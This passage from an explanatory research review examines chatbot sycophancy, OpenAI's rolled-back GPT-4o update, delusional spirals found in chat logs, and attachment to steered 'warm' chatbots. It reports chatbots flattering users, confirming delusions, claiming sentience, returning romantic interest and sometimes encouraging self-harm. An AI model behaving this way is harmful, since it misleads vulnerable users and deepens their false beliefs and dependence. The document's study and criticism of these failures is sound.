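Another possibility is that better models gave people less to complain about. If Claude's code fails less often, fewer users will click thumbs down over it, and personal conversations will make up more of the feedback even if they haven't changed. The share of thumbs-down ratings fell from about 24% in October 2024 to 16% a year later. But if all the missing complaints were about failed tasks, the rest of the feedback would have grown only from 76% to 84% of the total, or by about a tenth. That seems too little to produce a sharp increase by itself. Several causes probably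 contributed, and these data can't show how much of the rise, if any, came from Claude's own behaviour.

### What users liked

Overall, 79.8% of user ratings were thumbs up. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, whether it involved beliefs, value judgments or actions. The same pattern held across topics, so it isn't just that people give more generous ratings when they talk about their feelings than when they debug code.

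When users appeared to have acted against their values, they gave a thumbs up much less often than average. This is partly because regret was the main sign used to identify such actions, and people who regret following advice rarely praise it. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, their ratings stayed above average. A company that relied on ratings to find its mistakes would therefore learn about actions users regretted, such as sending a text message, but miss false beliefs, such as belief in an imaginary conspiracy.

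These ratings don't prove that people prefer disempowering replies. Few users rate anything, and those who do rate the whole conversation, including parts unrelated to the risk. They also didn't see a more careful reply for comparison.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether people discussed a topic more in months when conversations about it were riskier. For mental health and psychology, the correlation was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two things that both rise over fourteen months will correlate strongly.

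### Would training reward it?

Developers usually train a chatbot on the scores of a preference model, and rarely on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. So the researchers tested directly whether such a model would favour disempowering replies.

The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message that could prompt a reply supporting disempowerment, such as a request for Claude to make a decision. They chose the 360 most likely to prompt one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment.

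In the test, called best-of-*N* sampling, the researchers take *N* of the replies and keep the one that the preference model scores highest. When *N* is 1, the preference model has no influence. As *N* grows, there are more replies to select from, so the ones kept increasingly reflect the model's scoring, much as they would under stronger training. The share of disempowering replies among those kept would rise with *N* if the model tended to score them higher than other replies, and fall if it scored them lower.

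Using a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, hardly changed the share. So training on this signal would not have made Claude much more disempowering on these prompts, but it would not have fixed the problem either. User ratings alone would suggest a worse result. However, the prompts were artificial, and Anthropic's preference model may differ from those of other companies.

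Sharma and colleagues also give examples in which the preference model scored the disempowering reply higher. In one, a user with a report due at 5pm hasn't eaten by 1pm and begs the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply, which scored 0.84, orders the user to eat at once, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other, which scored −0.14, also recommends food and then the report, but adds that the user knows best and asks what sounds more doable. If the scores follow the usual formula for such models, in which people prefer the higher-scoring reply with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)) when the scores differ by *d*, about 73% of raters would choose the first.

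It would be hard to call those raters foolish, because the advice is almost the same and a tired, hungry person has asked not to make another decision. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes graded replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase like "you know best". Some of what they count as disempowerment is probably good, brisk help.

### What flattery does to a quarrel

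Sharma and colleagues only observed conversations, so they couldn't show that Claude's replies changed anyone's mind. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that could show this kind of effect, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 chatbots, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average, the chatbots did so 49% more often than people. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder retells one example, in which the writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer was that visitors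 should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o, then a popular OpenAI model, called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The comparison with people covers only replies that clearly took a side. For the typical chatbot, 885 of the replies to 3,027 general requests for advice did so. The tests took place between March and August 2025, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, so they are limited evidence about newer models.

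The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's readers had sided against the writer. Participants then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as justified, and half to a version instructed to treat them as unjustified. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

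| Effect of the flattering chatbot, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflicts | Participants' own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 points (62% and 43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 and −1.03 points (28% and 21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. A friendlier tone made no difference to participants' judgments. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but flattery influenced them just as much.

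Participants also rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In both the live chats and the first experiment with imagined conflicts, they said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. This stated intention is the only basis for the word "dependence" in the title. Planning to use a chatbot again isn't dependence in the usual sense of finding it hard to stop or to manage without it.

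A bigger problem is that the experiments had no neutral chatbot. They compare flattery with criticism, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as agreement. But without one, the numbers in the table don't measure how much flattery affects someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody.

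The live chats also lacked an independent judgment of who was right. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot disapproved of everyone. Some participants who came away feeling more in the right may well have been right, and some who decided to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if we trust the Reddit readers, but participants had less at stake in them. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a single conversation can change how people judge a quarrel, but weaker evidence that it makes their judgment worse.

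A possible explanation is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. A woman who hears only about her own feelings for eight rounds has no new reason to call her sister. Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery. They described the flattering chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, and in one experiment flattery had a stronger effect on those who thought the adviser was objective. Cody Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, similarly told Parshall in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that flattery deprives people of the truth and may affect them more when it comes from a computer they consider objective.

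### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already given users' approval more weight in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which it began releasing on 24 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the chatbot then began to praise almost any idea, including harmful ones.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several signals determine which replies score well, including whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

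The checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. The small group seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable test results and released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

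By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release, even if trial users like the model.

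This case shows that the conflict between approval and users' interests can affect a real product, though it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its diagnosis as an early one. OpenAI relied on user approval both to train the model and to check whether the training had worked, and was misled both times. A company that does this will tend to miss the faults that users enjoy.

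### Wanting agreement and wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their approval finding. Training on short-term preferences may be at fault, or people may have a robust desire to defer. The second explanation deserves serious consideration because users asked for these replies, often explicitly, and deference isn't harmful in itself. If someone wants a chatbot to decide, it isn't obvious that a company should refuse.

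But in much of what users approved of, the chatbot was agreeing with them, so they weren't deferring to it. Deferring means accepting an answer you might not like. Suppose a man asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, and his chatbot always says no. He gets his own opinion back, and it now seems to come from an impartial judge. He might value it less if he knew the chatbot would have reassured his brother in much the same way. His thumbs up is therefore poor evidence that he wants flattery, and training on it is a mistake even if the goal is to give people what they want.

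The user with the unfinished report, by contrast, knew what they were asking for and got sensible instructions. A chatbot that insisted on exploring their values first would be annoying and would put its developer's idea of autonomy ahead of the user's wishes. This user's approval probably does reflect a real wish to defer, and I see no fault in training that rewards it.

Messages to partners and relatives are harder to judge. People who ask Claude to write to an ex may sincerely want to hand over the task, then regret the message the next morning. They liked it enough to send it, so a rating given at the time could not have revealed the problem. A company has to decide whether to go by what users wanted when they asked or how they felt afterwards.

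Developers could find out more by asking people to rate the same advice again a few weeks later, or after reading the best case for the other side. If people still approved of the advice in both cases, it would be hard to attribute their approval to bad training. For now, I think flattery is mostly a training problem, while a fair share of the requests for decisions and scripts reflect what people want, at least at the time. That fits Anthropic's conclusion that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough, since a chatbot can be honest and still make decisions that its user would have been better off making alone.

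## How does a chatbot draw someone into false beliefs?

One flattering conversation can leave people too sure that they were right in a quarrel. A delusional spiral develops over weeks or months, as the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's false claims. The user may end up certain of something that nobody around them believes. The press often calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

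### From office work to a false universe

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) draw on press reports to retell the story of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for everyday office tasks in early 2025. Torres had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, and although the spiral continued, he survived.

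Other people describe a similar path. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral with a general-purpose chatbot. Participants often started with practical or creative work. One said the chatbot was a "resource tool" at first, but this "turned into some emotional venting".

Many then began a large project with the chatbot. According to the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (2026), the topics included quantum physics, cryptography and metaphysics. Flattery is hard to detect in subjects like these. Someone who has written a theory of quantum gravity can't test it at home, and their friends probably can't judge it, so the chatbot's praise may be the only seemingly expert opinion they hear. Some participants came to treat the chatbot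 as an "intellectual authority".

The chatbots praised participants as well as their ideas. One participant recalled the chatbot "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". Another believed the Tao was speaking to them directly and that they had a job to do. Several came to think the chatbot was sentient, and some formed romantic attachments they hadn't been looking for.

Someone who believes she has made a historic discovery can dismiss her husband's doubts by deciding that he hasn't understood it. Participants rejected the concerns of people around them, including relatives. Some lost sleep or money, or strained their relationships, and some publicised their work, contacted outsiders or tried to patent it. As they listened to fewer people, they depended more on the chatbot to judge whether any of it was true. One participant tried to get the chatbot to help analyse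 the spiral.

Nine interviews can't show how common this is or whether the steps usually come in this order. The researchers recruited from an online community of people who had been through spirals, so they are unlikely to have interviewed anyone who still held the beliefs. People who have recovered may also remember the events as more orderly than they were.

### Inside the chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs, which don't depend on memory. The logs came from 19 people, or in some cases their families, who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many were recruited through a support group, and journalists referred some others. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, or about 20,600 messages per person. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82,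 so some must have been very long.

The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and listed behaviours that seemed worrying and reasonably common. They started with 53 and ended with 28, which they call codes. The codes cover sycophancy, affection, delusions, thoughts of harming oneself or others, and users' mental health. The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm required at least 9.

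| Who wrote it | What the message contained | Share of that side's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Any sign of sycophancy | over 80% |
| Chatbot | Grand significance for the user or the user's ideas | 37.5% |
| Chatbot | A summary of what the user had just written | 36.3% |
| Chatbot | A claim or hint that it was sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot | A claim that other people admire the user | 3.6% |
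| User | Delusional thinking | 15.5% |

The paper also gives a lower figure for sycophancy, over 70%, perhaps because that figure weights each participant equally. Both figures overstate the chatbots' sycophancy, because the paper counts summarising the user's message as a sign of it, and good listeners summarise too. The chatbots' claims of grand significance are harder to excuse. One called a user's idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

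#### How well the raters agreed

To check Gemini, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the fact that raters sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human raters and 0.566 between Gemini and their majority view. Gemini matched the majority on 77.9% of ratings, and the kappa formula implies that about 49% would have matched by chance.

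This agreement is only moderate, partly because the task is hard. A user who writes that consciousness creates holograms may believe it or may be drafting a novel. On whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, Gemini's kappa was only 0.08, barely better than chance. The broad pattern in the table is probably right, but the decimals are not reliable.

Gemini's labeling errors matter most for rare types of message. It flagged 133 user messages as containing violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages it had flagged for suicidal thoughts. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide.

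#### Who is missing

All the participants had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The study therefore can't show how common spirals are, or that flattery sets them apart from other conversations. If the same chatbots were just as flattering to people planning holidays, the 80% figure would explain little about why these 19 became deluded. Logs from heavy users who never lost touch with reality would help answer this, but the study didn't include any.

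The risk also depends on the model. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now old. Some newer models do much better in tests. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations between six chatbots and 30 invented people. Each person had two versions, one only distressed and the other also deluded. In the deluded version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41% and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%.

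The weaker models usually recognised distress in both versions, but they were much less likely to direct a deluded user to help. In one example, a small Llama model intervened when a user disclosed self-harm, but praised the same behaviour as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose. Each simulated conversation lasted only 16 turns, so the good results for GPT-5.5 and Claude are weak evidence of how those models would behave three months into a delusional spiral. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in real conversations with GPT-5.

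#### Affection and long conversations

All 19 participants expressed romantic or friendly affection for their chatbot, and all treated it as sentient at some point. The chatbots encouraged this. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest itself and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

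Conversations also ran more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot had written it. This mainly means that declarations of love occur in long conversations, because Moore and colleagues compared messages at the same relative point in each conversation. Halfway through, 200 messages remain in a conversation of 400, but only ten remain in a conversation of 20. Declarations of love may make conversations longer, or people may declare love only once they have been talking for hours. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities.

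### How true statements can mislead

Flattery accompanied delusions in the logs, but that doesn't explain how flattery could produce them in someone who reasons well. Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether it could.

Their simulated user wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more strongly she believes something, the more often she voices it. The chatbot considers two pieces of evidence and reports one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, making something up if necessary. She updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but she assumes that the chatbot is always impartial.

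The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always impartial, the user hardly ever became 99% sure of the false answer. This happened more often as the chatbot became sycophantic more often, reaching half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. In that case the replies don't depend on the truth, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first.

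A chatbot that made up claims at random also misled her, but less often. Random claims don't depend on her opinions, so adopting a mistaken belief doesn't bring her more claims that support it.

#### Twenty true facts

The researchers then prevented the chatbot from making anything up, though it could still choose which of the two facts to report. Spirals became less common, but they still increased with sycophancy.

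Suppose, as a simplified example, that a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his neighbours are spying on him. Every night he asks a chatbot about it, and it gives him one true fact that fits his suspicion, such as that a van was parked outside or that one of the neighbours used to work for a security firm. He reasonably judges that each fact is 1.5 times as likely if they are spying as if they aren't.

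The odds start at 1 to 99, and by Bayes' rule each fact multiplies them by 1.5, so after *n* facts they are 1.5^*n* / 99.

| Facts reported | Odds that they are spying | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 37% |
| 15 | 4.4 | 82% |
| 20 | 33.6 | 97% |

Every fact is true and his arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly treats facts that the chatbot selected as if he had come across them by chance.

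Suppose a randomly chosen fact about the neighbours looks suspicious 60% of the time if they are spying and 40% of the time if they aren't, the same percentages Chandra and colleagues used. A randomly chosen fact is then 1.5 times as likely to look suspicious if the neighbours are spying. Now suppose the chatbot looks through ten facts each night and reports a suspicious one if it finds any. It will find at least one on 99.4% of nights if the neighbours are innocent (1 − 0.6^10) and on 99.99% of nights if they are spying (1 − 0.4^10).

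The man will therefore hear something suspicious almost every night in either case. Each report should multiply his odds by only about 1.006, so after twenty reports his probability should be 1.1%, not 97%. Having more material to choose from lets a chatbot mislead him more reliably, and chatbots can draw on a lot of it.

#### Does it help to know?

The man could protect himself if he knew how the chatbot chose its facts, but he can only guess. Chandra and colleagues simulated a warier user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. She did much better than the trusting user. Still, a chatbot that was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time misled her more often than an impartial one did. When it was sycophantic more often than that, she tended to notice and stop relying on it.

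A chatbot restricted to true facts misled this wary user more than one that could make things up. The researchers think this is because it is harder to detect that a chatbot is choosing which facts to present than that it is inventing them. Checking each of the man's twenty facts would only reassure him, because they are all true, so he would need to ask what the chatbot had left out.

The model shows that flattery alone can cause a spiral, but not that it did so in Torres's case. The simulated user has no feelings, never gets tired, and starts out thinking the false answer is as likely as the true one. If she began with only a 1% belief in the false answer, she would voice it in about one round in a hundred, and a sycophantic chatbot would mostly support the truth. The man with the neighbours ends up at 97% because he brings up his suspicion every night, however little he believes it at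 first. Anxious people often return to unlikely fears, so the example is plausible, but the spiral depends on that habit as well as on the chatbot.

The simulated user also has nobody else to talk to. If the man's sister gave him an equally weighty innocent fact each night, her facts would cancel the chatbot's, and he would stay at 1%. Cutting ties with relatives, as Torres did, removes that protection.

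### Who influences whom

In the Bayesian model, the chatbot follows the user's opinions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined whether real chatbots also lead users, using a nearly identical set of logs from 19 people. Users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs.

The researchers used the earlier messages in a conversation to predict whether each new message would endorse a delusion. In their statistical model, every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades over time. They estimated how strong this influence was and its half-life, the number of turns it takes to fade by half. They also calculated how much influence had typically built up at any point in the conversations.

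| Influence | Strength (in log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Typical effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

A user's announcement of a cosmic discovery strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but this direct influence almost disappears within a few turns. The chatbot's own earlier replies affect its later ones for longer. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it.

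This makes sense because a language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. Once it has called a theory a breakthrough, more praise fits the text better than a sudden claim that the theory is nonsense. Companies normally want their chatbots to be consistent, but in a spiral, consistency preserves the error. Reducing flattery might therefore not be enough, and Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a bad reply.

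A chatbot can also add new material to a belief. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who asked a chatbot to scan a restaurant receipt for hidden messages. According to press reports, it produced supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. A friend who only wanted to please him might have agreed that the receipt looked odd, but would be unlikely to have invented those references. A chatbot can also continue for as long as the user does, without getting tired or irritated as a friend would. Another man in the review had spent more than 300 hours talking to one.

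#### Prediction and influence

Mehta and colleagues also tried a version of their model in which chatbots have no influence on users. It fitted the data significantly worse, so knowing what the chatbot has written helps to predict what the user will write next. They point out that this is weaker than showing that the chatbot's messages caused the user's.

The topic of conversation could explain part of the result. A user and a chatbot are both likely to endorse a theory of everything while they are discussing it, and neither is likely to do so once they start talking about dinner. The chatbot's last message may predict the user's next one simply because it shows what they are talking about.

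Labelling errors could also contribute, because human raters disagreed with about a third of the labels that marked a user's message as delusional. The model therefore has an inaccurate record of what the user has been writing, and the chatbot's messages may improve its predictions by supplying some of the missing information. The labels also describe messages rather than beliefs. The study is fairly good evidence that chatbots keep delusional talk going, but weaker evidence that they make users believe it more.

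### Does heavy use cause the illness or follow from it?

People who are becoming ill may talk to chatbots more. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a lot and is full of ideas, and at three in the morning may have only a chatbot to talk to. Heavy use would then come before a diagnosis even if the chatbot did no harm.

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. So a delusion about chatbots is not enough reason to blame a chatbot for it. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers when someone asks whether it is sending secret messages, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that sycophantic replies may reinforce psychotic thinking.

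Augustin and colleagues distinguish two roles a chatbot might have. As an *amplifier*, it makes existing symptoms worse. As a *catalyst*, it brings on new symptoms in a previously healthy person. The evidence for the two roles differs, and much of the dispute is about the catalyst role.

#### The missing wave of patients

John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that he had expected a wave of patients after reading about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Pharmaceutical Technology that if chatbots were causing psychosis out of nowhere, hospitals everywhere would be seeing massive increases in cases.

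Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, these observations make a very large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. Suppose a clinic normally sees 200 new patients with psychosis a year. That number will typically vary by about 14 from one year to the next by chance. If chatbots caused ten extra cases, a 5% increase, nobody at the clinic would notice. Across a whole country, the same increase could mean a lot of people.

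OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is more than half a million people, but in a group that large, many would be ill even if chatbots didn't exist, so the estimate doesn't measure how many cases chatbots caused.

#### Danish patient records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a study by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues, who searched a Danish psychiatric service's records on 53,974 patients from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found mentions in the notes of 126 patients. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by contributing to delusions (11 patients). For 32 patients, the notes described apparently constructive uses, such as seeking company when lonely or learning about an illness.

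The 38 patients' records can't establish a rate of harm. Staff hadn't systematically asked patients about chatbots, so the search probably missed many cases, but nobody knows how the 38 would have fared without a chatbot. Because all of them were already psychiatric patients, the records are better evidence for the amplifier role than for the catalyst role. Østergaard thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible precaution even without proof that chatbots make healthy people ill.

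#### Individual cases

Morrin and his colleagues reviewed 20 cases reported in the media in a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. According to Augustin and colleagues' summary of the review, the recurring themes were spiritual awakening, a sentient AI and romantic attachment. The cases tended to start with ordinary use, followed by a gradual loss of touch with reality and then changes in behaviour, much as in the Stanford interviews. In the abstract of *Delusions by design?* (2026), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues write cautiously that chatbots "appear to amplify psychotic thinking". Newspapers prefer dramatic stories and rarely have access to a full psychiatric history, so these cases are useful for describing spirals but are poor evidence of what causes them.

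*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) has better information on a single patient, including her chat logs. The 26-year-old woman had no history of psychosis. After long sessions with a chatbot, she came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and the chatbot assured her that she wasn't crazy. She improved with treatment, but three months later the psychosis returned and she went back to hospital briefly.

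When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a symptom, they look at whether the symptom returns when the patient takes the drug again. The woman's relapse resembles such a test because she was again using chatbots intensively. But she had also stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, which can cause psychosis. She had been taking stimulants and sleeping little before the first episode too. Any of these factors, or several together, could have been responsible.

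Torres's story has the same problem. He increased his ketamine intake on the chatbot's advice, so he was already taking a drug that can make the world seem unreal. The advice may have harmed him through the drug as well as through the ideas. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, the doctors concluded that the chatbot had reinforced their patient's delusions but was not the primary cause of the illness.

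According to Augustin and colleagues, no reported case has established that a chatbot caused delusions. The evidence is considerably better for the amplifier role than for the catalyst role. In the logs, chatbots plainly endorse and extend delusions, and it would be surprising if this never made the delusions worse. It is still unknown whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic. The two roles may also be hard to tell apart, because a person with no diagnosis can still be vulnerable, and a few nights without sleep may be enough to make someone so.

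### A study that could decide it

In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard asks for more case reports. These would help describe the problem, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Researchers could learn more by following a large group of people for several years, starting before any of them became ill. With participants' consent, they would collect chat logs and ask regularly about sleep, drugs, mood and unusual beliefs. If people usually began to sleep badly and hold strange beliefs before their chatbot use increased, it would be more likely that illness led to the heavier use. If use increased first, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause of the illness. However, a divorce or a lost job could lead to both heavy use and illness, and researchers couldn't detect that from the order of events alone.

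A randomised trial would deal with this problem. Mehta and colleagues rightly say that it would be unethical to induce delusions in an experiment, but a trial could try to prevent them without giving anyone a worse chatbot than they already had. A company with a new safeguard, such as a model better at recovering from its own mistakes, could give it to a random half of a group of users some months before the rest. Researchers would then compare psychiatric emergencies in the two halves, using hospital records that participants had agreed to share.

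The trial would have to be large. If one user in 10,000 had a serious episode within a year and the safeguard prevented half of these episodes, researchers would need about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. No clinic could recruit that many, but the two groups together would be about 0.1% of the 800 million people who, according to Augustin and colleagues, use ChatGPT every week.

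If the protected group had fewer emergencies, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot's behaviour had caused some of the emergencies in the other group. If the groups did not differ, the result would be harder to interpret, because the safeguard might not have worked. Researchers would need to check the logs to see whether the chatbot had stopped endorsing delusions. To tell whether the chatbot had triggered delusions or worsened an existing illness, they would also have to record each person's psychiatric history at the start and look separately at those who had none.

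## How does attachment to a chatbot become dependence?

Most people who grow attached to a chatbot never develop strange beliefs because of it, but some become dependent. They find it hard to stop using the chatbot or to function without it, or it displaces sleep, work or time with other people. According to an OpenAI estimate cited by Bengio and colleagues, about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which is 1.2 million of 800 million users. Nobody knows how many of them are dependent, because people can be attached to a chatbot and still find it easy to stop using it.

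### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, which is the urge to seek it out or continue with it. People normally want what they like, but they can feel one without the other. Many people, for example, check their phones all day and enjoy very little of it.

Suppose the woman who was unsure about her marriage talks to a chatbot every night. At first the replies surprise and comfort her. After a month she can predict most of them, so she enjoys them less. But she has got used to calming down this way before bed and has stopped phoning her sister, so a night without the chatbot is now harder than it was before she started using it.

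Dependence can grow even as a user enjoys the chatbot less. Repeated use strengthens the habit as it wears out the novelty, and the habit matters more when the user has fewer alternatives. If a user says the chatbot has become a bit dull, that is weak evidence that she will soon stop using it.

### Turning warmth up and down

To find out whether liking and wanting diverge in this way, researchers need to follow people for weeks and control how the chatbot behaves. MIT and OpenAI tried this earlier in a 2025 randomised trial. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, added a way to adjust the chatbot's behaviour in measured steps.

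Two randomised trials involved 3,532 UK adults. In the main trial, 2,026 people talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people used a chatbot in a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. We will call chatbots with a lot of it warm and those with little of it cold. A warm chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own, confides in the user and shows interest in the relationship, while a cold one is formal and impersonal.

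The chatbot was Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that outsiders can modify. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Kirk and colleagues trained another list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, on about 16,000 examples that each paired a warm reply with a cold one. They adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold replies more likely. During the trials, they changed the activations at layer 31 like this:

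new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added to the model or subtracted from it. At 1 the whole vector is added, at −1 the whole vector is subtracted, and at 0 the model is unchanged. Each participant talked to one of five versions, with λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

Instructing a chatbot to be warm is simpler than steering it, but users can undo the instruction by asking the chatbot to behave less like a friend. In the researchers' tests, such requests lowered the warmth of instructed models by about four points on a ten-point scale, but changed the steered model's warmth by less than 0.25 points.

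Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either UK politics or personal and emotional topics, and gave only some of the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations.

The warmer settings were also much more sycophantic in separate tests, so the trials can't distinguish the effect of warmth from that of flattery.

### Less pleasure, more attachment

Participants answered most questions on scales from 0 to 100. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

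| What participants reported | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| Chatbot was engaging, after the first session | +11 |
| Chatbot was engaging, after the twentieth session | +4 |
| Chatbot was helpful | no clear difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
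| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

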